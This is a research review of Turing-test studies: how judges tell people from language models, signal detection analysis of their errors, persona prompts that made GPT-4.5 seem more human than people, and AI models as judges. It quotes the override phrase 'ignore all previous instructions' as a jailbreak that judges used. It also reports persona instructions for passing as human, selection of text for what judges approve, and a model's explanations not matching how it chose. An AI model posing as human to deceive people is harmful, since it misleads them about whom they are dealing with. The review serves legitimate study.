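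| Li and colleagues, recorded speech | Nine speech systems | 13% in English, 30% in Chinese |
| **Choice between a person and a machine** | | |
| Zhang and colleagues, live | GPT-3.5 | 0% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2026, five minutes | GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| | LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% |
| | LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% |
| | GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| | ELIZA | 23% |
| | GPT-4o without persona | 21% |
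| Jones and Bergen, 2026, 15 minutes | GPT-5 with persona | 59% |
| | LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% |
| | ELIZA | 17% |
| Segersven and Henttonen, in Finnish | ChatGPT 5.2 | 44%, and 8% undecided |

Rates in the upper half mostly stay near a third, even though the machines range from old chatbots to GPT-4. Rates in the lower half vary from zero to 73 per cent, depending largely on the machine and its instructions.

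### Do judges now expect too much of machines?

Jones and Bergen thought the low human pass rate in 2024 probably reflected changing assumptions about AI. They argued that people are easy to identify when machines are poor, and that judges should mistake more people for machines as they become more confident in what machines can do. If this is right, people will find it harder to prove they are human as machines improve, even to a judge who is talking only to them.

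The three-party results can't settle the matter, because a better machine produces more errors in that design even if nobody's expectations change. Judges once caught nine machines in ten, and now they pick GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the real person. The same problem applies to the paired answers in the study by Zhao and colleagues. Separate verdicts are a better test because a two-party conversation with a person contains no machine. If judges start to make more mistakes about people there, the reason must lie in the judges, the witnesses or the way researchers run the test.

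The record here tends to support Jones and Bergen. Judges took 3 of 20 people for machines in 1991, at least 3 of 18 in 2003, and 5 of 30 in the 2014 tests with Eugene Goostman, where they could call either witness human or machine. These rates are 15 to 17 per cent. The rate in 2024 was about twice as high, even though the human witnesses were told to seem human, which should have made them easier to recognise.

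But the early samples are so small that the rise could be much less than it looks. The contests also recruited judges and witnesses differently from the later experiments, and such differences can greatly affect the rate. Li and colleagues found a gap of 17 percentage points between English and Chinese dialogues on the same website, about as large as the apparent rise since 1991. Their English rate, 13 per cent, is lower than the rate in any of those three contests.

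Written tests have not shown a clear rise in how often people are taken for machines since language models arrived. Judges mistook people for machines about 34 per cent of the time in Jones and Bergen's earlier work, 33 per cent in 2024 and perhaps 34 per cent in the Turing Hotel in 2026. Models improved enormously over that period, and judges presumably noticed. If judges' expectations pushed the rate up, most of the increase may have happened by the time of the first of these tests. Differences between the tests may also hide a further rise.

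There is little direct evidence of what judges expected. In the PNAS study, Jones and Bergen asked participants how intelligent they thought AI was, and the answers predicted accuracy among the people from Prolific but not among the students. Zhao and colleagues found that judges still treated long answers as a sign of a machine after GPT-5 had stopped writing longer answers than people. That suggests expectations influence verdicts, but these judges went wrong because their idea of a machine was out of date, not because they expected too much.

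Judges' mistakes also depend on what they expect machines to be good at. In 1991 at least one judge took Cynthia Clay for a machine because she knew so much about Shakespeare. Judges today also expect AI to be knowledgeable, and in the PNAS study this often helped them. Those who explained their choice by saying that a witness lacked some piece of knowledge were among the most accurate. Expecting machines to know more makes judges more likely to mistake a human expert for a machine, but less likely to make that mistake about a person who doesn't know the answer.

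It is uncertain whether judges now mistake people for machines more often, but if they do, a plausible explanation is that they expect machines to talk better than they used to. Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the human part of the 2024 experiment every year, recruiting judges and witnesses the same way each time, and asking the judges beforehand how well they expect a machine to talk.

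## Can judges not tell people from machines, or do they lean towards one verdict?

Judges who mistake a third of people for machines may be unable to tell the two apart, or they may answer "machine" whenever they are in doubt. Tests with language models mostly support the first explanation. Judges in these tests lean towards "human", if anything, yet they still mistake more than a quarter of the people they meet for machines. With the most convincing machines, they are right less than half the time, which a bias towards either answer can't explain.

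### Sensitivity and response bias

Psychologists separate the two explanations with signal detection theory. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, write that it suits any area of psychology where people must tell two kinds of stimuli apart. In a two-party Turing test, the theory assumes that each conversation gives the judge an impression of how human the witness seems. People usually seem more human than machines, but impressions of both vary, so some people seem less human than some machines. The judge has a cut-off and answers "human" for every witness above it.

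Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression of people and the average impression of machines. Response bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. Both come from two pass rates:

d′ = z(share of humans called human) − z(share of machines called human)

c = −½ × [z(share of humans called human) + z(share of machines called human)]

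The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 per cent gives 0, 84 per cent gives about 1 and 16 per cent gives about −1. A d′ of 0 means the judge can't tell people from machines at all. A negative c means the judge leans towards "human", and a positive c means the judge leans towards "machine".

In the 2024 experiment by Jones and Bergen, judges identified 67 per cent of people and 54 per cent of GPT-4 witnesses as human. The z values of these rates are 0.44 and 0.10, so d′ is 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34 and c is −½ × (0.44 + 0.10) = −0.27.

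| Machine | People called human | Machines called human | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67% | 54% | 0.34 | −0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67% | 50% | 0.44 | −0.22 |
| ELIZA | 67% | 22% | 1.21 | 0.17 |

A d′ of 0.34 is very low. If half the witnesses were people and half were GPT-4, a judge with the best possible cut-off would be right 57 per cent of the time. If ELIZA replaced GPT-4, such a judge would be right 73 per cent of the time.

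The judges in Jones and Bergen's *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* could tell people from GPT-4, though not very well. They judged people to be human more often than they did GPT-4, and the paper's own analysis found that this gap was unlikely to be chance. Jones and Bergen chose their title because GPT-4's pass rate was not reliably different from 50 per cent, but 50 per cent is the right comparison only for judges who don't lean towards either verdict.

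The values of c in the last column change sign because ELIZA seems much less human than GPT-4, which moves the midpoint. The judges did not become more suspicious when they met ELIZA, and the human pass rate is the same 67 per cent in every row. A judge's c therefore describes a leaning relative to particular machines, not a fixed trait of the judge.

In the comparison with GPT-4, judges mistook fewer people for machines because they leaned towards answering "human". Had they been equally good at telling people from machines but not leaned either way, they would have taken 43 per cent of people for machines instead of 33 per cent.

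### Misjudging people without being suspicious

A later experiment shows the same pattern with different judges. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) reports 616 two-party games among 111 undergraduates, 221 with a human witness and 395 with a machine. The machines were ELIZA and versions of GPT-4o with different instructions. The live judges correctly identified 71 per cent of the people and 60 per cent of the machines, which gives a d′ of 0.81 and a c of −0.15. Although they leaned slightly towards "human", they still took 29 per cent of the people for machines.

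These judges' sensitivity was so low that they would have had to accept about 80 per cent of the machines as human to cut the share of people they mistook for machines to 5 per cent.

A sensible strategy can also lead judges to mistake many people for machines when most witnesses are machines. Machines made up 64 per cent of the witnesses, so the live judges, who were right in 64 per cent of games, would have scored the same by answering "machine" every time. A judge with the same sensitivity who knew the mix and wanted only to be right as often as possible would answer "machine" in most doubtful cases. By the formulas above, such a judge would be right about 69 per cent of the time and would take about 62 per cent of the people for machines.

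People also mistake humans for machines when nobody has warned them about machines. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people worked on short tasks by text in groups of three, without being told that some teammates were AI agents. Afterwards, each participant labelled both teammates "human", "AI" or "not sure". They labelled 32 per cent of the AI teammates and 28 per cent of the human ones "AI". Their d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was 0.12, not reliably different from zero.

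Yan and colleagues describe the participants' leaning towards "human" as slight, but it was probably stronger than that. They measured it with β, another index of response bias, for which 1 means no leaning, and got 1.065. But in this model β equals e^(c × d′), so when d′ is close to zero, β is close to 1 however strongly people lean. In this report's terms, the same verdicts give a c of −0.54. Part of this leaning comes from counting "not sure" as a failure to say "AI". Without the unsure verdicts, c is still about −0.38, and the share of people called AI rises to 33 per cent.

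Yan and colleagues also calculated a d′ for each participant and concluded that nearly everyone was equally poor at the task. Their data can't support this conclusion. Each participant gave only two verdicts, so a very good judge and a lucky guesser would often get the same score.

### Worse than guessing

In the three-party test, judges can't lean towards "human" or "machine" overall, because they must label one witness human and the other a machine. A preference for the witness on the left would only pull their accuracy towards 50 per cent. Yet when GPT-4.5 played a persona in Jones and Bergen's games, judges correctly identified the person only 27 per cent of the time.

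The formula for d′ is slightly different here because the judge compares two impressions. Both vary, so the difference between them varies √2 times as much as either one alone, and d′ is √2 × z(share of correct choices). When 27 per cent of choices are correct, d′ is 1.41 × (−0.61), or about −0.87. Against ELIZA, where judges were right 77 per cent of the time, it is about 1.0, not far from the 1.21 of the two-party test in 2024.

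A negative d′ means that, on average, the machine seemed more human than the person. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), a study of language models as judges, explains why bias can't produce this result. A leaning towards "human" affects the verdicts on every text alike, so it can't make human texts look more machine-like than machine texts. A negative d′ therefore shows that the evidence the judge relies on ranks the texts in the wrong order.

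Judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the person in 73 per cent of games. If they had detected no difference between the two, they would have been wrong about half of the time, so they were responding to a real difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. The persona seems to have created much of this difference, because without it judges correctly identified the person in 64 per cent of games, a d′ of about 0.5.

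The same reversal occurred in a test with separate verdicts. Besides the live judges, Rathi and colleagues recruited 50 people from the same student population to read 50 of the finished conversations each. These readers called 73 per cent of the people human, but they called GPT-4o human 84 per cent of the time when its instructions were to write informally and make spelling and grammar mistakes. That gives a d′ of −0.38. They recognised ELIZA as a machine 88 per cent of the time, so they weren't simply inattentive or willing to believe anything.

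Across all the machines, the readers had a d′ of 0.69 and a c of −0.27, so they were a little less sensitive than the live judges and leaned a little more towards "human". Rathi and colleagues found no reliable difference in accuracy between the two groups. The readers also did not improve over their 50 conversations. Nobody told them until the end which verdicts were right, and their estimates of their own accuracy did not predict how accurate they were.

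### Is there anything in the text to notice?

Low sensitivity can mean the text contains almost no sign of who wrote it, or that it contains signs judges miss. Zhao and colleagues tested this with statistical models that used measurable features of the paired answers, such as length and punctuation. The models distinguished human answers from GPT-4's with 98 per cent accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93 per cent.

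The human judges did much worse. Sensitivity among those asked to find the person's answer fell by three quarters between GPT-4 and GPT-5, although the information in the text decreased only a little.

Yan and colleagues found an even wider gap. In groups of two people and one AI agent, a statistical model using features of the conversation identified the agent 95 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The model did about as well without response times, so its accuracy did not depend on the agent's speed.

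The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges. In both studies, the models were trained on answers or conversations labelled with the true identities, and the human judges had no such training. A model trained on labelled examples of one agent may also fail with another. Still, the results rule out the simplest explanation for the judges' errors in these two studies, which is that nothing distinguished the people from the machines.

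### When more judges help

If judges miss signs that are there, a majority vote among several of them corrects random errors but not errors they share.

Suppose three judges decide independently which of two witnesses is the person, and each has the same chance p of being right. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

In the three-party test, judges facing GPT-4.5 or LLaMa without the persona were right in 63 per cent of games overall. A majority vote of three such judges would be right 69 per cent of the time. Against GPT-4.5 with the persona, a majority vote would be right less often than a single judge.

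| Opponent | One judge right | Majority of 3 right | Majority of 11 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 and LLaMa without persona | 63% | 69% | 82% |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 27% | 18% | 5% |

A vote strengthens whichever tendency the judges already have. If most judges are wrong, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict, and that verdict will look more certain.

These figures assume that every game is equally hard, which is surely false. Judges might all recognise some people and all misjudge others. If every judge would give the same verdict in a given game, a panel would be right exactly as often as one judge. We can't tell from Jones and Bergen's data how often judges would agree about the same game, because only one judge saw each game.

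*Judging the Judges* provides some evidence, since about four readers gave verdicts on each conversation, in addition to the live judge. The readers mistook 27 per cent of the people for machines. A majority vote among three readers would reduce this to 18 per cent if every person had the same chance of being misjudged by each reader, but would leave it at 27 per cent if every reader misjudged the same people.

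### How often judges make the same mistake

Rathi and colleagues found that readers agreed with the live judge's verdict 68 per cent of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, their accuracy rates would have led them to agree on 60 per cent of the people and 51 per cent of the machines, or 54 per cent of all witnesses. The extra 14 percentage points mean that live judges and readers tended to be right and wrong about the same witnesses.

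Differences between the machines probably account for much of this. Almost every reader recognised ELIZA as a machine, while few recognised the informal GPT-4o, and the live judges may well have found the same machines easy and hard. Rathi and colleagues don't report agreement on the human witnesses alone, so we can't tell from their results how many of the people misled everybody. In the contests, Kevin Warwick's six failures and the three errors about Cynthia Clay suggest that some people do mislead everybody.

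The paper also gives Cohen's kappa, but the values don't match its percentages. Live judges said "human" in about 51 per cent of games, and readers did in about 56 per cent of their verdicts, so they would agree close to 50 per cent of the time by chance. Agreement of 68 per cent gives a kappa of about 0.36, but the paper reports 0.429, which would need agreement of about 72 per cent.

Rathi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.544 for agreement among the readers, which would require about 78 per cent raw agreement. But in their discussion they write that the readers disagreed 32 per cent of the time, which would give a kappa near 0.35. They may have calculated some of these figures from the readers' majority verdicts and others from individual ones, though they don't say so. On any of these figures, the readers agreed clearly more often than their accuracy alone would produce.

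Agreement also seems to depend on who the judges are. In an earlier version of the study, the live judges and readers came from different populations and agreed only 55 per cent of the time. Rathi and colleagues suggest that people from similar backgrounds have similar ideas of how humans and machines behave. The readers in the second study were also more accurate, which alone would raise agreement. But if Rathi and colleagues are right, judges from similar backgrounds agree more partly because they make the same mistakes.

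### Are the mistakes part of the test?

Kabbach (2025) argues in *Normality and the Turing Test* that the Turing test needs judges to make mistakes. Huma Shah and colleagues had written that Turing failed to allow for judges who make mistakes or are easily fooled. Kabbach replies that a machine can be indistinguishable from people only if judges are wrong about half of the time. On this view, Turing's "average interrogator" is the average of many people's verdicts rather than one ordinary person, and averaging smooths out each judge's own narrow idea of what is human.

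Kabbach adds that judges decide whether a witness seems normal, which often means familiar, rather than whether the witness is human. This answers an old objection by Hayes and Ford, two critics of the test, that someone must lose each three-party game, so half of humanity would fail a test of being human. Kabbach sees no paradox in a person failing a test of normality.

The argument is right about what a pass requires. It also fits the results with personas, since GPT-4.5 did far better when told to act like an ordinary young person. But GPT-4.5 needed only a page or so of instructions to pass, which counts against another of Kabbach's claims. He thought that models such as ChatGPT were unlikely to pass because developers train them to be exceptionally capable, and that passing would require training data full of normal human mistakes.

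Averaging is the weak point. Kabbach traces it to astronomers, who averaged many measurements of a star because the errors fell on both sides of its true position. The errors about GPT-4.5 fell mostly on one side, so averaging more judgments would only measure the judges' misconception more precisely. Kabbach accepts a related limit, that judges and witnesses must share an idea of what is normal, and that nobody can guarantee this when they may talk about anything.

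GPT-4.5 fails by Kabbach's standard, because a machine that regularly seems more normal than people can be distinguished from them. Jones and Bergen instead treat a win rate well above 50 per cent as stronger evidence than an ordinary pass. Signal detection theory supports Kabbach, since a d′ of −0.87 is as large a difference as one of +0.87. But it would be odd to say that GPT-4.5 failed when a judge had just picked it over a real person as the human.

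Researchers testing how well a machine imitates people can treat the judges' mistakes as data, but if they want to know how far to trust human judgment, they have to count those mistakes as errors, even when the judges agree.

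## What do judges take as signs of a machine, and who judges better?

Judges in Turing tests rely largely on how a witness writes. They take typing errors, slang and a relaxed tone as signs of a person, and polish and formality as signs of a machine. These signs help judges spot a language model that writes in its usual manner, but they mislead judges when the model is told to write casually, and they make people who write carefully seem like machines. Knowing about language models, or chatting with them often, hasn't reliably made people better judges. Regularly writing with AI seems to help, at least when judging articles. The best AI models now judge better than the average person.

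### What judges ask and what they notice

In the 2026 three-party test by Jones and Bergen, judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games, asking witnesses about things like their day or job. In half the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences, and in 19 per cent they asked whether the witness was human. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined.

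Judges were right most often when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, or when they tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make a model abandon its orders. Few judges did either. Asking about the weather or human experiences worked worst. This doesn't prove that odd remarks expose machines, since a judge who thinks of trying one may be a better judge anyway.

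The most common reason judges gave for their verdicts was linguistic style (27 per cent), followed by the flow of the conversation (23 per cent). Many could offer only a gut feeling. Verdicts were most accurate when judges mentioned something the witness didn't know or how directly the witness handled questions.

Both signs can still mislead judges about particular people. Judges held evasive answers against real people in 2008 and 2024, and held too much knowledge against Cynthia Clay.

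Segersven and Henttonen classified the reason for each of the 178 verdicts in their Finnish games. The table shows by how much correct verdicts outnumbered incorrect ones, excluding undecided cases.

| What the judge went by | Verdicts | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 10 more right than wrong |
| Language, such as slang and grammar | 58 | 20 more wrong than right |
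| Supposed abilities and limits of AI | 24 | 7 more right than wrong |
| Contact with the physical world | 14 | Even |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | 1 more wrong than right |

The two researchers at first classified 39 per cent of the verdicts differently, so the smaller gaps deserve little weight. The result for language is harder to dismiss. In 23 verdicts, judges explicitly treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, and they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The person recommended taking up exercise sooner and buying Bitcoin at 18. The model's answer lacked a comma and used a spoken form roughly equivalent to "gonna", and the judge decided because of these features that a person had written it.

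Judging by language is reasonable. In earlier imitation games, where people pretended to belong to a social group other than their own, language was consistently the best way to catch them. Human outsiders tend to get the slang wrong, but a language model can get it right and still have trouble with other things. In a test among rock climbers that Segersven and Henttonen describe, the model got the jargon and the facts right but couldn't write convincingly about fear.

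### Instructions for seeming human

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reprints the persona instructions that Jones and Bergen gave to GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, which cover nearly everything that judges look for. The model had to leave out apostrophes and final full stops, keep most replies under five words, and use slang such as "ngl" (not gonna lie) without overdoing it. It had to ask questions back, but not every time. It was not supposed to know much about the world or pretend that it did. If a judge asked about the weather, it had to make an educated guess, which may be one reason that question worked so badly.

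The persona's success doesn't show which of these instructions mattered. *Judging the Judges* gives clearer evidence that manner matters. Readers in that study called GPT-4o human 30 per cent of the time when it was told only to persuade the judge, 64 per cent when it was told to be sarcastic and moody, and 84 per cent in the informal version. The model's knowledge and reasoning ability were the same throughout.

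One judge in that study was 100 per cent confident that GPT-4o was a person because it used texting abbreviations such as "hbu" and "prob", which anyone can prompt a model to use. Another was 100 per cent confident that a real person was an AI, partly because the person had mentioned bringing chips and guacamole to a Friendsgiving dinner, a slightly unusual detail from their life.

### Rules of thumb from before ChatGPT

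People had mistaken ideas about AI writing before most of them had used a chatbot. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments with 4,600 people and 7,600 self-descriptions like those in job, dating and home-rental profiles. Some came from real websites and the rest from language models of GPT-3's era. In the three main experiments, people identified the source correctly only 50 to 52 per cent of the time.

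The judges agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would produce, so they weren't simply guessing. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.07. That is very little agreement, but because accuracy was so close to chance, Jakesch and colleagues took it to suggest that people shared some wrong rules. To find those rules, they measured which features made judges more likely to call a profile AI-written and which actually made it more likely to be AI-written.

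| Feature of the profile | Odds that judges called it AI-written | Odds that it was AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 10.5% higher | 23% higher |
| Repetition | 8% higher | 47% higher |
| Grammatical problems | 5% higher | 15% lower |
| Long words, unusual word pairs | Higher | Lower |
| First person, family topics | Lower | No clear difference |

Judges therefore gave too little weight to some good signs and lost the benefit by relying on bad ones. Jakesch and colleagues had a separate group mark profiles that were nonsensical, ungrammatical or repetitive, without having to decide who wrote them. A simple rule that treated nonsense or repetition as a sign of AI was right 59 per cent of the time. The evidence in the text was weak, but people could see it, and they did worse than the rule when they had to decide who wrote a profile.

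In the three remaining experiments, Jakesch and colleagues exploited the judges' mistaken rules. They trained statistical models to predict the judges' verdicts and used them to select AI profiles likely to seem human. New judges called 66 per cent of the selected profiles human, compared with 52 per cent of profiles by real people. The writing did not have to improve in any other way. Reward models also learn to predict people's judgments, so this is an early and fairly clean demonstration that selecting text by predicted approval can select for the judges' mistakes.

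The specific rules judges use to spot a machine have become outdated. Judges in 2022 leaned slightly towards treating bad grammar as a sign of a machine, perhaps because they pictured machines as clumsy. Some of Jones and Bergen's judges treated a typing error as a sign of a person. That rule is better when a model is writing normally, because Zhao and colleagues found that typing errors were among the features that best distinguished people's answers from GPT-5's. But by the time some judges had learned it, a line or two in a prompt was enough to defeat it.

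### Knowledge and practice

Choosing judges who understand AI may not improve accuracy. In the online test in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), people who knew more about language models were more accurate, as were those who had played more games. Education and frequency of chatbot use made no difference. But in the later three-party study, neither self-reported knowledge nor chatbot use had a consistent effect, and in *Judging the Judges*, also later, readers who knew more about language models were no more accurate.

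Some people are nevertheless extremely good at recognising AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and language models wrote the other half under the same titles. Four of the freelancers never used language models for writing. They judged 57 per cent of the AI articles to be AI-written, but also about 52 per cent of the human ones, so they were close to guessing.

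The other five often used language models for writing and editing, and received no training or feedback. Their majority vote was wrong about one of 300 articles, which was AI-written, so as a group they mistook none of the 150 human articles for AI. Individually, they mistook human articles for AI about 6 per cent of the time on average. That is far below the rate in written Turing tests, where judges typically mistake a quarter to a third of people for machines.

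Voting worked well here because the experts looked for different things. One noticed names, since nearly two thirds of GPT-4o's articles mentioned an Emily or a Sarah. Another checked whether quotations sounded like speech, and another whether the details served a purpose. Their errors also differed, so the majority usually corrected them. One expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human author and identified only 5 of the 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro. When Russell and colleagues gave o1-pro a guide to the experts' clues and told it to avoid them, the majority still identified all 30 of the resulting articles, though this expert identified none. If all five experts had relied on informality, the vote would have failed as badly as it does for judges facing GPT-4.5 with a persona.

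Differences in the length of the text and the judges' experience may explain why these results differ from those of the Turing tests. An article gives a reader hundreds of words in which to notice a habit, whereas the median three-party game had eight messages, and the persona's were very short. Turing-test researchers asked people how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots. Russell and colleagues' weak judges included people who used such models, but not for writing. People probably learn the habits of AI prose better by editing it every day than by asking a chatbot for recipes.

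Selection also matters. Russell and colleagues found one outstanding reader, then looked for four more with similar backgrounds. All four did well, so it probably wasn't luck, but five people are too few to show how common the skill is. The readers were paid $2 an article and had to write a paragraph justifying each verdict, so they had more reason to read closely than a student playing for course credit.

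Zhao and colleagues' study of short paired answers also suggests that exposure to chatbots can help. When the AI was GPT-5, frequent chatbot users were better than others at finding its answer. They relied on punctuation and typing errors, while others still relied on length, which was an outdated sign. But frequent users had no advantage when they were asked to find the person's answer, or when the AI was GPT-4.

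The wording of that instruction affected everyone. When the AI was GPT-5, people's sensitivity was 0.77 if they were asked to find the AI's answer and 0.27 if they were asked to find the person's. The two tasks are logically the same, since one answer was always human and the other always AI. People seem to have a clearer idea of what a machine sounds like than of what a person sounds like.

### AI systems as judges

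In an inverted Turing test, a machine does the judging. Early results were poor. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each judged 500 transcripts. GPT-3.5 was right 31 per cent of the time and GPT-4 36 per cent. GPT-4 judged the witness to be human in only 35 per cent of the conversations with people, but in 71 per cent of those with the most convincing GPT-4 witness. Both models recognised ELIZA as a machine every time.

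In *Judging the Judges*, GPT-4o was right 49 per cent of the time, apparently because it was biased towards answering "human", which it did for 81 per cent of the transcripts. It recognised 92 per cent of the people and 25 per cent of the machines, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 0.73, about the same as the human readers' 0.69. Its bias towards "human" was stronger than theirs, with a c of −1.04 compared with −0.27. With the same sensitivity and no bias, it would have been right about 64 per cent of the time. The paper instead concludes that GPT-4o was less sensitive than people to the difference between humans and machines.

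Newer models judge better than people do. *Inverse Turing Bench* uses 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's three-party games, and each judge must pick the conversation with the human witness. The people in the table are the original live judges, and "without persona" includes ELIZA.

| Judge | All pairs | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
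| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| People | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The persona lowered the models' accuracy by more percentage points than it lowered people's, but the models' accuracy didn't fall below half. GPTZero, a commercial detector that uses statistical patterns in the text, did best, at 89 per cent, and the persona hardly affected it. But it was right only 59 per cent of the time about ELIZA, which doesn't write like a language model. Both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 caught ELIZA every time.

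These scores may overstate the AI judges' ability. The best judges are newer than the witnesses they assessed, and Hager and colleagues point out that they may have been trained on those witnesses' writing. GPT-5 didn't have that advantage in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, because it judged answers by GPT-5. Its sensitivity was about 2 whether it had to find the person's answer or the AI's, compared with 0.27 and 0.77 respectively for people.

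AI judges share some mistakes with people, mainly that of taking informality as a sign of a person. GPT-4o labelled the informal version of itself human 95 per cent of the time, and it cited a casual tone and humour as signs of a person more often than people did. Its other errors and those of other AI judges differ a good deal from people's. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 agreed with the live judges on 44 per cent of the transcripts, close to the 46 per cent expected from their accuracy rates if their errors were unrelated. It agreed with GPT-3.5 on 69 per cent, so the two models judged more like each other than like people.

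Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked to find the person's or the AI's, so it did reasonably well at one task and worse than guessing at the other. People linked length with AI in both tasks. As a judge, GPT-5 relied on punctuation, repetition and typing errors, and was nearly always right about whether they pointed to a person or an AI.

GPT-5's explanations were less reliable than its verdicts. It described analytical tone and detail as signs of AI, but treated both as signs of a person when making its choices. People's explanations matched their own choices better. An AI judge may therefore give the right verdict without usefully explaining how to reach it.

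### Confidence and training

A judge's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Russell and colleagues' weak readers rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, not much below the experts' 4.4. In the three-party study, students who thought they had done well generally had, but this was not true of the Prolific participants. Finnish judges who looked for signs of a personal life ended up less confident than others, although that was one of the better strategies.

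In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers read pairs of texts and decided which one a person had written. Those told immediately whether each answer was right became more accurate and better at knowing when to be sure. Those given no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident. Participants had started with false expectations, for instance that AI writing would be stylistically rigid, and feedback helped correct them.

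Immediate feedback didn't help in one experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, where accuracy was still only 51 per cent. In another, they paid people for correct answers, and accuracy was 52 per cent. The profiles they used may have contained too little usable evidence to learn from, since even the rule based on nonsense and repetition was right only 59 per cent of the time.

Practice without feedback has had small and inconsistent effects. Accuracy rose slightly over 50 transcripts in the 2024 study by Rathi and colleagues but not in their 2025 one, and it rose among Jones and Bergen's Prolific participants but not among their students. Many readers in the 2024 study said they first looked for formality and perfect grammar, then learned to suspect forced slang and excessive informality. That change should help them catch more machines with a persona, but it also makes them more likely to mistake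 people who really write that way for machines.

In UC San Diego's account of the three-party study, Jones advises people to be much less confident that a stranger online is human. The GPT-4.5 results justify this advice, but doubt alone doesn't make a judge better at telling people from machines.

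## Does believing that a machine wrote something change how people rate it?

When researchers show people the same poem or story under different labels, people usually rate it a little lower if the label says that AI wrote it. Results for factual and political texts are more mixed. A rater who mistakes a person's work for a machine's may therefore mark it down. Whether this skews a comparison between people and AI also depends on how often raters recognise the AI's work.

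### Same text, different label

In 2024, Porter and Machery asked 696 people to rate ten poems on seven-point scales. Five were by poets including Chaucer, Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, and five were by ChatGPT in the styles of other poets. They randomly assigned people to three groups, telling one that named poets had written the poems, another that an AI program had, and the third nothing. Chen, Zhu and Zheng reanalysed the data in *Beauty Is Human* (2026) and found that people who were told that poets had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than people who were told that AI had.

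The group that was told nothing preferred the AI poems, rating them 5.30 on average for how good they were, compared with 4.18 for the human poems, even though an AI label would have lowered their ratings. Readers' ratings don't settle how good the poems are, though. The computer scientist Ernest Davis titled his 2024 reply *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*.

The 0.81 points probably overstate the dislike of AI, because the human label also named a famous poet. People may rate a poem higher if they think a well-known poet wrote it, whatever their view of machines.

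Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, separated the effect of the label from the effect of the text more cleanly by swapping the labels. They used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions of 30 of them. Each of 556 people saw five pairs and chose the version in each pair that better matched the intended style.

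| What people were told | AI version chosen |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the authors | 55.3% |
| The true authors | 47.8% |
| The authors swapped | 61.5% |

GPT-4's share averaged 54.7 per cent across the two labelled groups, almost the same as in the group without labels. The text therefore put GPT-4 about 5 percentage points above an even split, and the labels moved the result about 7 points up or down, enough to turn a preference for the AI's versions into a slight preference for Queneau's. The human label carried Queneau's name, so his fame may have contributed here too.

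People seem to have relied less on the label when they could check the text against a rule. One exercise bans the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. Twelve of 31 people chose that version when it was correctly labelled, but only 6 of 33 did when the label credited it to Queneau. The groups are small and the drop may be chance, but the human label didn't lead people to excuse the mistakes.

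The largest set of experiments suggests that people rate creative writing modestly lower when they believe AI was involved. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments between March 2023 and June 2024, with 27,491 participants according to the abstract reprinted in Lewis (2026), *Selling Advice*. People read pieces written with ChatGPT, and learning that AI was involved lowered their ratings by an average of 6.2 per cent, as Michigan Ross reports in *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and describing the work as a collaboration, but none of these changes reliably reduced the penalty. Readers also found the work less authentic when they believed AI was involved.

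### Experiments that found no penalty

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for labeling a story as AI-written. Each of 254 people read one of two very short stories, both written by Claude, with a label naming a human author, a label naming Claude, or no label. On a seven-point scale, ratings averaged 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label.

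This result doesn't contradict the larger set of experiments. With about 80 readers under each label, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 0.64 points in favour of the human label to 0.24 points in favour of the AI label. A penalty of 6.2 per cent would be about 0.3 points, well within that range.

The label did change how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They estimated that the human author had spent about 148 minutes on it and Claude about six. Readers who thought more effort had gone into the story also tended to enjoy it more, which may be one reason AI labels lower ratings in other studies. People with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when the label named Claude, but people with a high opinion of AI were not.

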